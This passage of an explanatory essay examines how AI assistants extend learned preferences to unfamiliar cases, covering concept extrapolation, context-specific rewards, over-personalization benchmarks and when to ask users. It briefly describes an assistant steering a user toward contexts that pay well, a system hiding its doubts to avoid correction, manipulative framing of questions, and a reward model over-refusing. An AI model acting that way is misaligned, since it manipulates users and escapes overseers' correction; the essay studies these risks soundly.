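gives the right cost for every evening in her past, whatever number a is, because L and O were always both 1 or both 0. With the stand-in, L is 1 and O is 0, so the cost is 20a. Sending the program is worthwhile if a is less than 0.25. But her history contains no evidence about a, and she may never have had a view about it, since she had no reason to separate being listed from being busy.

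A concept could splinter in too many ways to prepare for them all, but new examples can show which distinctions are needed, even if nobody labels them. Armstrong's interview describes a program that learns to sort images in which one digit sits above another. Two zeros count as "zero" and two ones as "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but the program could use hundreds, such as the left-hand curve of the upper zero. If zeros start to appear above ones, the program needs to distinguish the upper digit from the lower. If the left half of a zero appears joined to the right half of a one, it needs to distinguish the left side from the right. Similarly, an assistant can wait to decide whether a meeting requires a room, a fixed hour or a human host until it finds a meeting that lacks one of them.

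A learner also has to decide when an odd case deserves a new distinction. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) proposes a criterion based on minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the shortest one, counting the exceptions it has to list. Say a new dimension takes 20 units to describe and each exception takes 5. One exception doesn't justify a new dimension. Six exceptions that all depart from the existing concepts in the same direction would take 30 units to list, so adding the dimension makes the description shorter. If the six have nothing in common, it is better to treat them as noise.

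This is a sensible rule for prediction, but it would treat the hospital's call as noise, because the call happened once and resembles no other exception. The woman would say it was the most important call of the year. The criterion measures only how much a distinction shortens the description, which can differ from how much the distinction matters to her.

### From repainted cars to uploaded minds

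Extending a concept is sometimes trivial. A car in a color nobody has used before is still a car. Armstrong places this case at one end of a continuum, with changes in our basic account of what exists at the other. In between, an old concept may have one successor, several or none. Energy in Newton's physics has a fairly clear successor in Einstein's. Temperature has at least two: the quantity physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of heat or cold. Fire and air, as the ancient Greeks understood them, have no real successor in physics, although the Greeks' prediction that a rock will fall through the water of a pond has held up well.

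When a concept is replaced by several more precise ones, a preference may clearly be about one of them. On a winter morning, a metal bench and a wooden one can have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. A man who has told his assistant to avoid cold seats wants the wooden bench, because he cares about how cold a seat feels, not its temperature.

Suffering in an uploaded mind is a much harder case. An upload would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to talk and behave as she does. Suppose a system has learned that people want it to prevent suffering. In every case it learned from, suffering came with a body, stress hormones, attempts to escape, an awful feeling and usually a memory. The upload has no body and no hormones, but it begs the operator to stop. The operator can restore it to a copy from an hour ago, so that it remembers none of the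 distress. He can run it a thousand times faster, which would fit nearly seventeen hours of distress into one minute of real time. He can also run two identical copies side by side, and it is unclear whether that would double the suffering or only run the same suffering on two machines.

The upload talks much like a person but is made of something very different, so resemblance doesn't settle the question. The reasons behind the preference don't help much either. Most people want to prevent suffering because suffering is bad, and they can't give a further reason, just as Hume's man couldn't say why he hated pain. Part of the difficulty may be ignorance, since there may be a fact about whether the upload feels anything. If it feels nothing, the copies don't matter. But if it does feel pain, we would still have to decide how to count identical copies, and we have never needed a rule for that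 in our dealings with one another.

### Whether values have to guide the repair

Sotala (2019), in *Concept Safety*, proposes treating concepts, and whole ontologies, as tools for achieving our values. On this view, when a concept stops serving that purpose, people should reshape it so that it does again. For example, under an old legal doctrine, American landowners owned the air above their land with no upper limit, which would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. In 1946 the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine, but it still sided with a North Carolina farmer whose chickens had died of fright under low-flying military planes. The narrower concept of ownership protected people's use of their land while still allowing air travel.

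If concepts are tools, a system with different uses for them may develop concepts that people don't share, which Sotala calls alien concepts. Cooks count tomatoes as vegetables because they go in savory dishes, and botanists count them as fruit because they hold seeds. They can at least explain the difference to each other. A program trained to predict which calls people answer might group hospitals with parcel couriers, because people answer calls from both, and then put a courier's call through at nine in the evening as it would a hospital's.

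Armstrong doubts that values come first and concepts second. If most of our preferences are attached to our concepts, we have no separate list of values to consult when those concepts change, and better concepts can undo some of our preferences. He therefore worries about what happens to sympathy for the sick when someone breaks the concept of "disease" into parts. He also discusses purity at length, a moral value he mostly doesn't share, because its incoherence is easier for him to see. He treats making it coherent as practice for values he does hold, such as preventing harm, which he suspects are just as incoherent in unfamiliar situations.

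Both views imply that a system can't learn human concepts first and leave human values for later. Robert Miles argues for this directly in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short note about *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is a proposal for getting AI systems to report truthfully what they know. Under the proposal, a system would learn human concepts from factual questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" It would then tell people what a plan leads to, and they would judge the plan by their own values, which the system would never have to learn. Miles's argument has four premises:

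1. The system learns from factual questions and true answers about some range of situations.
2. A plan may lead to situations so strange that human concepts no longer clearly apply.
3. People revise their concepts in such situations, and how they revise them depends on their values.
4. The factual questions and answers, by design, do not represent those values.

So even if the system has learned people's present concepts perfectly, it can't infer from its data how they would extend those concepts to the strange situations.

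If a plan replaced the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy, a jeweler who cares about cut and clarity would say the diamond is still on the pedestal, while a woman who inherited it from her grandmother would say it is gone. They agreed about every earlier case, but here they would disagree about a question that had looked purely factual.

The third premise needs the most support. Miles asserts it and mentions that Alex Flint, another researcher, was working towards proving related claims. It seems wrong for some concepts. Measurements of the speed of light forced physicists to revise their idea of mass, and a physicist with quite different moral views would have had to make much the same revision. The premise is more convincing for concepts such as harm, ownership and attendance, which are also the kind that people's preferences tend to involve.

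The fourth premise is too strong, because factual data also contain information about values. If a thousand questions concern the diamond and none concern the dust on the pedestal, a learner can guess which of them people care about. Armstrong gave a subtler example on AXRP. A programmer may tell a filter that numbered lists are probably clickbait and think of this as a fact. But clickbait is material that attracts people's attention when that isn't good for them, so the programmer has put a judgment about what is good for people into the filter. A clever system could infer a fair amount about people's values from such data, but hardly everything, since a thousand questions about where the diamond is would still not show whether its owner would accept a copy.

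### Philosophy as part of the job

People already have a practice for extending concepts to strange cases, and Joe Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that much of philosophy consists of it. For example, philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief. If someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, her belief is true and justified, but most people would deny that she knows the time. To reach reflective equilibrium, a philosopher can change the definition or overrule the intuition. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to do a lot of this, because they will make decisions unlike any that people have faced, in a world that AI has changed.

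He divides the problem into capability and disposition. He expects capability to come eventually with general ability, since a sufficiently advanced system would know how people would extend a concept. He worries more about disposition, which means getting the system to extend the concept that way when it could extend it in other ways.

Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy because he suspects that some questions have no correct answer. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People who start from the same values can refine them differently and reach different verdicts. We may still want a system to refine them our way because it is ours, even though we can't describe it very well. Teaching it would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics. People also differ in how they reflect, so someone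 has to choose whose way the system learns, just as someone has to choose whose wishes it serves.

Carlsmith doesn't exaggerate the difficulty. People often get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, without serious consequences. A system's concept of honesty only needs to survive the pressure the system will actually put on it. He also observes that whatever makes a case marginal often makes it matter less. For example, someone who values life has little to lose whether or not a self-copying pattern in a computer program counts as alive. This seems right about the pattern but wrong about uploads, because the ease of copying an upload helps make it a marginal case and would also let one careless operator cause pain on an enormous scale.

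In many cases the system can ask. Carlsmith's main example of where this fails is manipulation. Very capable systems will be able to predict and steer people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can, so they will constantly have to judge what counts as manipulating someone. The situation may be too complicated for a person to follow, or there may be no time to explain it. The explanation can also be manipulative. If the assistant asks, "Shall I send the program so you can put the children to bed?", the woman will probably agree. If it asks, "Shall I let a program speak for you in front of your boss?", she will probably refuse. Both descriptions are accurate, so the assistant needs a concept of manipulation to choose between them, and that is the concept it wanted her help with.

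Mistakes here are also hard to detect. Developers can train a system on forecasts because each one eventually turns out right or wrong, but no later event settles an answer in ethics. Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of people working through live cases, and letting systems reflect under controlled conditions to see what they conclude. That would show whether people now endorse the systems' conclusions, but not whether they would be right to.

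### Choosing among the heirs

A critic could say that concept extrapolation only restates the original problem. The assistant has now split "attend" into being listed and being busy, but it still has no value for a.

Armstrong replies in the AXRP interview that most of the difficulty is in getting the right extension on the list. Most machine learning methods produce only one extension, though some algorithms now keep several candidate goals. If a system that learned from videos of happy people can't determine whether its goal is to make more videos or to make people happy, a person can tell it which is right with one word. But Armstrong considers asking a person a stopgap for today's systems, and would like methods that still work when people can't judge the options.

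One of his suggestions is to combine the candidates cautiously, giving each one diminishing returns. Suppose the assistant has ten evenings to allocate and two readings of what the woman wants from them, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If it adds up the weighted evenings, it does best by giving all ten to the first reading. If it instead maximizes

0.6 ln(x) + 0.4 ln(10 − x),

where x is the number of evenings that go to the first reading, the best split is six and four. Neither reading loses everything, which is what we would want if either might be right. The method needs something divisible, so it is less use for a single meeting that the program must either attend or miss.

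Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a harder case. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it high at every length, or high until the record reaches some future length and low from then on. Her behavior so far fits both. Once the record reaches that length, the two extensions are opposites, and averaging them with equal weights leaves her with no preference.

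Armstrong conceded that cautious combination is a placeholder and that it breaks down when the candidates directly oppose each other. But he thinks other considerations would rule out the reversal. The reversal makes the preference more complicated, no other human value seems to behave that way, and people would say, if asked, that they don't want theirs to. When pressed on how a system would know this, he compared the difficulty to the problem of induction. Filan's example is grue with a blockchain in place of a date. The critic is therefore partly right, since concept extrapolation needs prior beliefs about what human preferences are like, as the similarity method did. But concept extrapolation has the advantage of showing the assistant when those beliefs alone determine the answer.

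### The islanders and the plane

Even a good way of choosing might have no right answer to find. The philosopher Mark Wilson invented a case illustrating this in 1982, and *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* retells it in a version adapted by Henry Jackman. The people of an isolated island call birds "aves". They believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. A military plane passes overhead, and an islander named Edwin calls it an ave. When it lands, he sees that it isn't alive. He concludes that he was wrong to think all aves were alive, and that by "ave" he had always meant a flying thing.

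In the other version of the story, the plane has already crashed when Edwin finds it. It lies still in the forest with room for people inside, so he takes it for an odd sort of house. If he later learns that it once flew, he concludes that he was wrong to think only aves could fly, and that he had always meant a bird. Edwin's history is the same in both versions until he encounters the plane. In both, he sincerely says that his meaning never changed, yet the two meanings are incompatible.

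Suppose the islanders also have a rule against harming aves. They would protect the plane after the landing, but break it up for the metal after the crash. If a system had to extend their rule before any plane arrived, it is hard to see what would make either extension right.

Jackman defends *temporal externalism*, the view that how people go on to use a word can help determine what they mean by it now. In *Construction and continuity*, Jackman (2020) explains that this applies where past use leaves open what a word covers. It would allow people to improve a concept without changing the subject, because the improved version would be what they had been talking about all along. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin's supposedly constant understanding of "ave" would already have to allow for events he knows nothing about. Jussi Haukioja, who also defends the view,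 requires only that Edwin be disposed to accept correction from later use, but the same paper argues that this disposition would rest on the same mysterious understanding.

Jackman reports a criticism by Sarah Sawyer that is more troubling for preferences. She argues that temporal externalism leaves too little room for a whole community to be wrong. If whatever people come to accept is what they meant all along, no extension they accept can be a mistake, even one that an AI system led them into. It seems safer to say that past use left the matter open and that Edwin made a decision without noticing.

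This undermines an attractive test for concept extrapolation, asking people afterwards whether the system extended their concept properly, because Edwin would say yes in both versions. The same doubt applies to Armstrong's favorite example of success. He sees a fairly straight line from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, but the people who now call this a faithful extension grew up with its results.

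A partial reply is that some extensions don't depend much on the order in which cases arrive. Many arguments against votes for women relied on false beliefs about what women could do, and people could discover these errors in almost any order. If someone reaches the same verdict whichever case she considers first, that is some evidence that the verdict was already implicit in what she cared about. The evidence is never complete, since even five cases can arrive in 120 different orders.

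The woman could end up like either Edwin, depending on which meeting the stand-in attends first. If it first attends a dull budget review while she reads to her children, she may decide that sending it isn't attending, and that her instruction was always about her own time. If it first agrees in her name to a deadline she can't meet, she may decide that of course sending it counts as attending, and that she never wanted to be answerable for anything in the evening. Because the assistant chooses which invitation the stand-in accepts first, it could settle what she counts as attending without either of them noticing. It would do better to describe both meetings to her before sending the stand-in to either, and to describe them in the opposite order on another day. If her answer changes with the order, the assistant should tell her so and let her decide what the instruction will mean from now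 on.

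## Fourth answer: keep the preference where it was learned, and ask

Similarity, reasons and revised concepts can all extend a preference to a new case without the person's help. According to the fourth answer, most of what a system learns about someone is a set of judgments about one kind of situation. The system can rely on those judgments in that kind of situation, but it should ask in others. The woman's forty refusals would settle how the assistant should handle colleagues' invitations on ordinary evenings at home. If a client proposes nine in the morning in Tokyo, the refusals would only give the assistant a reason to check with her.

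### What a rating is a rating of

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the main argument for this view. People who rate a language model's replies usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. They are judging *goodness of a kind*, as when someone judges that something is a good knife, and not whether the reply was good for the person who asked. A rater who compares two plans for losing ten pounds in a week may rightly prefer the clearer one and still think that nobody should follow either. If developers use those ratings to decide what to recommend to someone with an eating disorder, they are relying on judgments of clarity, and they never asked the raters whether either plan would be good for that person.

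Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little wrong with using a single score within one context. People buying groceries usually know how much extra they would pay for quality, and people planning a trip know how much comfort they would give up to save time. But these trade-offs change from one context to another. The woman might take a five o'clock flight to save fifty dollars when she is going on vacation, but refuse the same flight on the morning of a presentation. She still likes sleep and money just as much, but an assistant that had learned the trade-off from her vacations would wrongly book the early flight.

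They conclude that reward models built from such ratings are "unlikely to generalize beyond that context". That seems too strong for some preferences, since people who want accurate answers about cooking want them about taxes too. The claim is more convincing when applied to how raters weigh one good thing against another. The reward model that favored refusing a question about yogurt had learned to value caution, which people do want, but gave it as much weight as a dangerous request would call for.

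An obvious repair is to give the system a different reward for each context, R(s, c), where s is the situation and c the context. This creates a new problem if the system tries to maximize its total over time,

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …,

because it then gains by spending more time in contexts that pay well. Suppose the assistant typically earns 9 points for handling an invitation and 4 for planning a family trip. It would do better if the woman had more invitations and fewer trips, and it might find ways to bring that about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system that ranks outcomes within any fixed sequence of contexts but has no preference between sequences, so it has no reason to steer her. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

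They would align a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a good assistant rather than with the user's preferences. One of those standards is to avoid "unwarranted extrapolation of preferences from one context to another". But a good assistant wouldn't ask about every new case. If a user had said "no evening meetings", for example, it wouldn't check whether that also applied on Tuesdays.

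### Assistants that remember too much

Many chat assistants now store what they learn about a user and use it in later conversations. Using it where it doesn't belong is called *over-personalization*, a common form of over-extension that researchers have begun to measure.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the request are the same within each pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations. In one pair, a user who will drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand wants help choosing a drink at a market. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn in the second. When Claude Opus 5 had four replies to choose from, it chose the pour-over in the first situation and the urn coffee in the second. When it had to write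 its own reply to the second, it advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

The other models behaved similarly. In the table, a success means that a model got both situations in a pair right.

| Model | Success when choosing a reply | Used the preference in both written replies | Success when writing replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
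| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Different scoring explains only part of the gap between choosing and writing. On pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it still used the preference in both of its own replies at least 71.8 percent of the time. So a model can recognize where a preference stops and still apply it beyond that point. A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true of someone without applying to the case at hand, raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing replies from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. Checking whether the preference is on topic doesn't help. A filter that did this judged the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6 percent of pairs,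 since a taste in coffee is relevant to any coffee order.

One language model wrote the situations and another judged the written replies, though two people who checked 200 revised pairs almost always agreed about where the preference applied. Lu and colleagues left out replies that offered two options without choosing one, and a reply had to complete the request to count as a success, so a model that answered with a question would have failed. That is reasonable here because the prompt already contains the deciding fact, but it means the results don't show whether these models would ask if the fact were missing.

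Preferences about style seem easier to contain. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users and asked for formal messages to 39 kinds of recipient, such as a tax agent or a loan officer. Each user had five preferences, such as a humorous tone or a nickname. GPT-5.2 applied 40.95 percent of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86.48 percent. One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" An instruction to use only preferences that suited the task reduced these rates to 21.52 and 12.80 percent, and both models still applied at least about 85 percent of the suitable preferences. Turning on explicit reasoning in two families of models increased both suitable and unsuitable uses.

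In an earlier test, *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) gave 1,700 items to six older models. Access to memories by itself lowered the models' scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a model that knows nothing about a user can't bring the user's hobbies into an answer about something else. The models without memory scored nearly 100 on such items.

These three benchmarks use invented users or other people's conversations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people compare pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply in each pair drew on the person's memories.

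| Instruction to the model | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers selected questions where memory changed the reply most, so the figures describe the cases that matter here, not an average conversation. In those cases, memory was about as likely to make a reply worse as better. Automatic judges chose the replies with memory substantially more often than the users did, so a developer who tuned an assistant with such a judge would make it extend preferences further than its users want.

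### When a question is worth its cost

A person's time is worth something too, so the assistant needs a rule for when to ask. Let p be the probability that the preference applies to the new case, which the assistant might estimate from a generalization gradient. Let L be what the woman loses if the assistant acts on the preference and it doesn't apply, and let q be what a question costs her. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so asking is better when

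(1 − p)L > q.

Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure that she would want it to decline an invitation (p = 0.9), and count the burden of one question as 1 (q = 1). If declining wrongly would mean a loss of 5 (L = 5), perhaps because she would miss a mildly useful workshop, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the assistant should decline without asking. If the loss would be 50, perhaps because she would lose a client, the expected loss is 5 and the assistant should ask. It can act alone only if p is at least 1 − q/L, which is 0.8 for the workshop and 0.98 for the client.

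The rule compares asking with acting on the preference, but the assistant can also set the preference aside. If doing so would cause her a loss of M when the preference does apply, the expected loss is pM. Asking is worthwhile only if it causes a smaller loss than either alternative. In the earlier example of a call from an unknown number, the assistant was 95 percent sure that her instruction applied, and wrongly refusing the call was a hundred times worse than wrongly putting it through. If wrongly putting it through causes a loss of 1, the expected losses are 5 for refusing the call and 0.95 for putting it through. A question at nine interrupts her about as much as the call would, which is also a loss of about 1, so the assistant should put the call through without asking.

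*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version for agents that can choose among many questions. For each question, the agent estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, once it had the answer. It subtracts a penalty for asking, picks the question with the highest result, and stops when no result is above zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no positive value as information if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it may do, or how good its options are. If the woman will be on a plane without internet at eight, her assistant has no reason to ask whether she would like to join a meeting then.

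People follow something like this rule, though more crudely. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people answer questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When the list of drinks was short, people simply listed everything, but when it was long, they more often asked what the customer wanted if they couldn't guess. In a second experiment, 118 people read requests such as to fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there were two possibilities instead of one, but a third possibility didn't raise the rating further. When a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only about 4 points. People seem to ask once they notice any doubt, and to adjust a little for how bad a mistake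 would be.

### Noticing that a case is new

The rule needs a value for p, and an assistant that doesn't notice that a case is unusual will set p too high. Some safety researchers therefore study, as a separate problem, how a system can recognize unfamiliar cases and act cautiously in them.

Developers seldom release a system that behaved badly throughout training, so if it behaves badly later, a likely cause is some difference between the new situations and the old ones. Broader training would help, but it can't cover situations that don't exist yet, and some cases remain ambiguous however well the system has learned. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, then one day find a vase in the way. Its training is compatible with protecting the vase, ignoring it or smashing it, so more skill at making coffee won't help. A person could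 watch the robot constantly, but that becomes impractical with thousands of robots. Instead, the robot could detect that the situation is new, then ask for help or do something safe until help arrives.

Results on the second step are encouraging. In one mathematical setting where some mistakes are irreversible, an agent that can consult a mentor eventually performs about as well as the mentor, while the fraction of the time it asks falls to zero. Agents built on language models tend to continue despite signs of danger, but a prompt telling them that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harm, raised their safety scores by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03.

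The first step is harder, because every case is new in some way. The system has to detect differences that matter to the preference, and a general detector of unusual inputs has no information about which those are. Applied to the woman's calendar, it might flag an ordinary invitation from a colleague with an unusual name and miss the Tokyo meeting, which looks like any other meeting at nine in the morning. Sophisticated detectors showed a similar weakness in video game tests. When the goal was no longer in its usual place, they did worse than a simple rule to ask for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. That rule works when a mistake leaves the system stuck, but an assistant that wrongly refuses a call can carry on with no sign that anything went wrong.

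A system that detects its uncertainty may still misestimate it. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that chat models assign to their answers are poorly calibrated, although answers with higher probabilities are still right more often. Such rough estimates may be good enough for the workshop, where any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, but for the client the assistant has to distinguish 0.97 from 0.99.

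The program also assumes that the system will report its doubts honestly. A system that already had other aims could hide its doubts to avoid being corrected. Supporters reply that they want to use the approach during training, to produce a system that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask. The approach would do little to catch a system that had already learned to deceive.

### What developers tell their models

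*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. An assistant is too literal if it accepts an eight o'clock "workshop" because the woman mentioned only meetings, and too liberal if it cancels her dinner with friends because she said she wanted her evenings free.

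OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision had added two principles for models that act in the world. They should stay within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and prefer actions that can be undone. OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026 and mentioned no change to either principle in its summary of that revision.

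The preference for reversible actions fits the act-or-ask rule well, since L is usually largest when nobody can undo the mistake. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the rest of the calculation to the model, and "implicitly" leaves open whether the woman, by agreeing that her assistant could manage her evenings, also agreed to let it send a program to a meeting in her place. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target, not as a description of what its models already do.

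### Trouble with asking

The most familiar complaint is that an assistant is useless if it keeps asking questions. If the woman has to approve every refusal, she might as well manage her own calendar, and after the tenth question of the day she may start approving requests without reading them.

The rule already takes some of this into account, because q rises as she gets tired of answering. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested an assistant that asks only when it expects the benefit of an answer to outweigh the burden of asking. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. When users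 could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often chose not to ask. Language models simulated the users, so we can't tell from this study how soon real people would lose patience. Ordinary reasoning models were no substitute for the explicit calculation, and they asked for less clarification as they reasoned more.

One answer can also cover many cases. A 10 percent chance of wrongly declining one workshop doesn't justify a question. But suppose thirty similar workshops will come up this year, and she would never notice that the assistant was declining them. Now there is a 10 percent chance of losing 30 × 5 = 150, so the expected loss is 15, and a single question is well worth asking.

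This reply makes the fourth answer less of an alternative to the other three. The assistant can use one answer for thirty workshops only if it has decided that they are alike in the ways that matter to her, which it must judge by similarity or reasons. Keeping a preference "where it was learned" requires the same judgment, because no evening is exactly like an earlier one, and an assistant that never extended a preference could never use one. The fourth answer is better understood as a limit on how far the other three should go without asking her.

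A second complaint is that an assistant can't avoid choosing by waiting for a reply. If it holds the hospital's call while it messages her, the doctor may hang up, and the result is the same as a refusal. The coffee robot can stop where it is, but some systems, such as a driverless car on a freeway, can't pause safely. The assistant therefore has to estimate the consequences of waiting, as it would for any other action, and look for an option that keeps both possibilities open, such as accepting an invitation provisionally. When there is no such option and no time to ask, it has to act on its best guess about what she would want.

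She may also have no answer ready, and whether people have settled wishes about new cases is a separate question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their comparisons of chat replies three days later and preferred the same reply only 68 percent of the time. The figure was 73.9 percent for comparisons where they had first called one reply much better. Suppose each person had a settled preference and reported it correctly with probability a on each occasion. Two reports would then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.68 when a is 0.8. If the woman's answers were no more reliable than that, an assistant that was 90 percent sure her instruction applied should still be 69 percent sure after she said it didn't. If wrongly applying the instruction were as bad as wrongly ignoring it, the assistant would apply it whatever she said, so it would have had no reason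 to ask. The 0.8 estimate is based on only ten people judging chat replies, though, and she is probably surer about her evenings.

It would also be intolerable for an assistant to ask her, hear "no" and go ahead anyway, because she has the right to decide about her own calendar whether or not her answer reveals an earlier wish. So when she has no view about stand-ins, the assistant can ask her to decide instead of asking what she has always wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant facing a hard choice doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed decision. It might tell her that the program would leave her evening free, that her colleagues would treat its promises as hers, and that she can say no to this meeting without ruling out the next. If she replies "fine, send it" while putting on her coat, that settles tonight's budget review,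 but it is weak evidence about the next meeting, and the assistant shouldn't record that she likes stand-ins in general.

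## How people limit their own wishes

All four answers depend on what people would want in situations they haven't faced yet. Philosophers have studied how much of a wish people leave unstated, and psychologists have tested how people apply instructions, rules and past rewards to new cases. Some of the most useful evidence comes from medicine, because patients sometimes write down their wishes years before anyone has to act on them.

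### A fish, but not just any fish

The philosopher Delia Graff Fara imagined a woman, Fiona, who wants to catch a fish but would be satisfied only by an edible one big enough for a meal. If Fiona pulls up a poisoned minnow, she has caught a fish but doesn't have what she wanted. Yet it was true that she wanted to catch a fish. Fara concluded that a report of someone's desire can be true even when it leaves out part of what they want.

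This conflicts with the natural view that the words after "wants" give the content of the desire, so anything that makes those words true satisfies the desire. Beliefs do seem to work this way. If Fiona believes that she has caught a fish, the minnow makes her belief true.

A common account in linguistics shows how the two can come apart. Let D be the set of possible outcomes that fit everything a person desires, and let p be the set of outcomes in which some statement is true. Then

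the person wants p if and only if D ⊆ p.

Suppose a lake holds a hundred possible catches. Forty are boots and clumps of weed, and sixty are fish, of which fifteen are edible and large enough. All fifteen are fish, so the formula correctly implies that Fiona wants to catch a fish. But a guide who took her at her word and gave her one of the sixty fish at random would satisfy her only one time in four. On this account, the outcomes that would satisfy a person all fit the stated wish, but they may be only a small share of the outcomes that fit it.

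The formula isn't quite right, since the larger set "a fish or an old boot" also contains the fifteen, and hardly anyone would say that Fiona wants a fish or an old boot. The outer limit can be wrong too. If she is hungry, a crab might please her just as much, though she never mentioned crabs.

Defenders of the natural view can reply that Fiona has two desires. The minnow satisfies her general desire to catch a fish but not her more specific desire for a meal, and we say she didn't get what she wanted because the meal matters more to her. Critics can also point out that Fara relies on disputed intuitions about when people get what they want.

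A later argument tries to rely on behavior instead of intuitions. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and wants some milk. People tend to do what would satisfy their desires. Millie would reach for fresh milk but not for milk she knows has spoiled, so spoiled milk must not satisfy her desire. One could object that she wants the spoiled milk a little, but that her wish to avoid a foul taste outweighs this desire. If so, she should see something good in the spoiled milk, as a dieter sees something good in the cake he turns down, but she probably sees nothing good in it.

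Whichever side is right, a system that follows only Fiona's words will bring her the minnow. The example favors the second answer fairly strongly, because "edible" and "big enough for a meal" come from her reason for fishing. If she fished for sport and released her catch, a large inedible fish would satisfy her. Resemblance is less helpful, since a poisoned trout looks just like a good one. But the argument shows only that her words leave out part of her wish, and a system would still have to find out why she was fishing.

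### How much leeway people give

An *advance directive* is a document that tells doctors and relatives how to treat a person who can no longer decide. In 1992 Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues interviewed 150 dialysis patients who could still decide for themselves. They asked whether the patients would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much leeway others should have to override that wish if that were in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent would give no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot, and 31 percent complete leeway. Following every directive exactly would therefore go against what most of these patients wanted, but so would letting others override every directive at will.

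Kim, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *How Important Is ‘Accuracy’ of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?*, asked a similar question about medical research. They surveyed 503 people aged fifty or over living near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Respondents read about four imaginary studies of Alzheimer's disease and said whether they would want to take part if they had the disease and could no longer decide for themselves. Respondents then said how much leeway they would give a close relative to choose the opposite.

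| Imaginary study | Would want to take part | Would give some leeway | Would give complete leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal fluid test | 84% | 54.5% | 14.5% |
| Trial of a new drug | 92% | 55.1% | 15.5% |
| Trial of a vaccine | 55% | 52.3% | 9.1% |
| Gene transfer by brain surgery | 48% | 47.3% | 9.7% |

People who gave their relatives leeway mostly explained that the relatives might learn something nobody knew yet, such as evidence that a vaccine had become safer. Those who refused tended to do so on principle. One wrote that "the choices I make about my fate are mine".

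The leeway also depended on what the person had chosen. Among people who wanted to take part in a study, 74 to 81 percent would let a relative keep them out of it. Among people who didn't want to take part, only 36 to 43 percent would let a relative enroll them. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust their families. Still, the gap fits a common view that others need a better reason to do something to us that we refused than to skip something we allowed. If people think about software the same way, software should be slower to find exceptions to a "no" than to a "yes".

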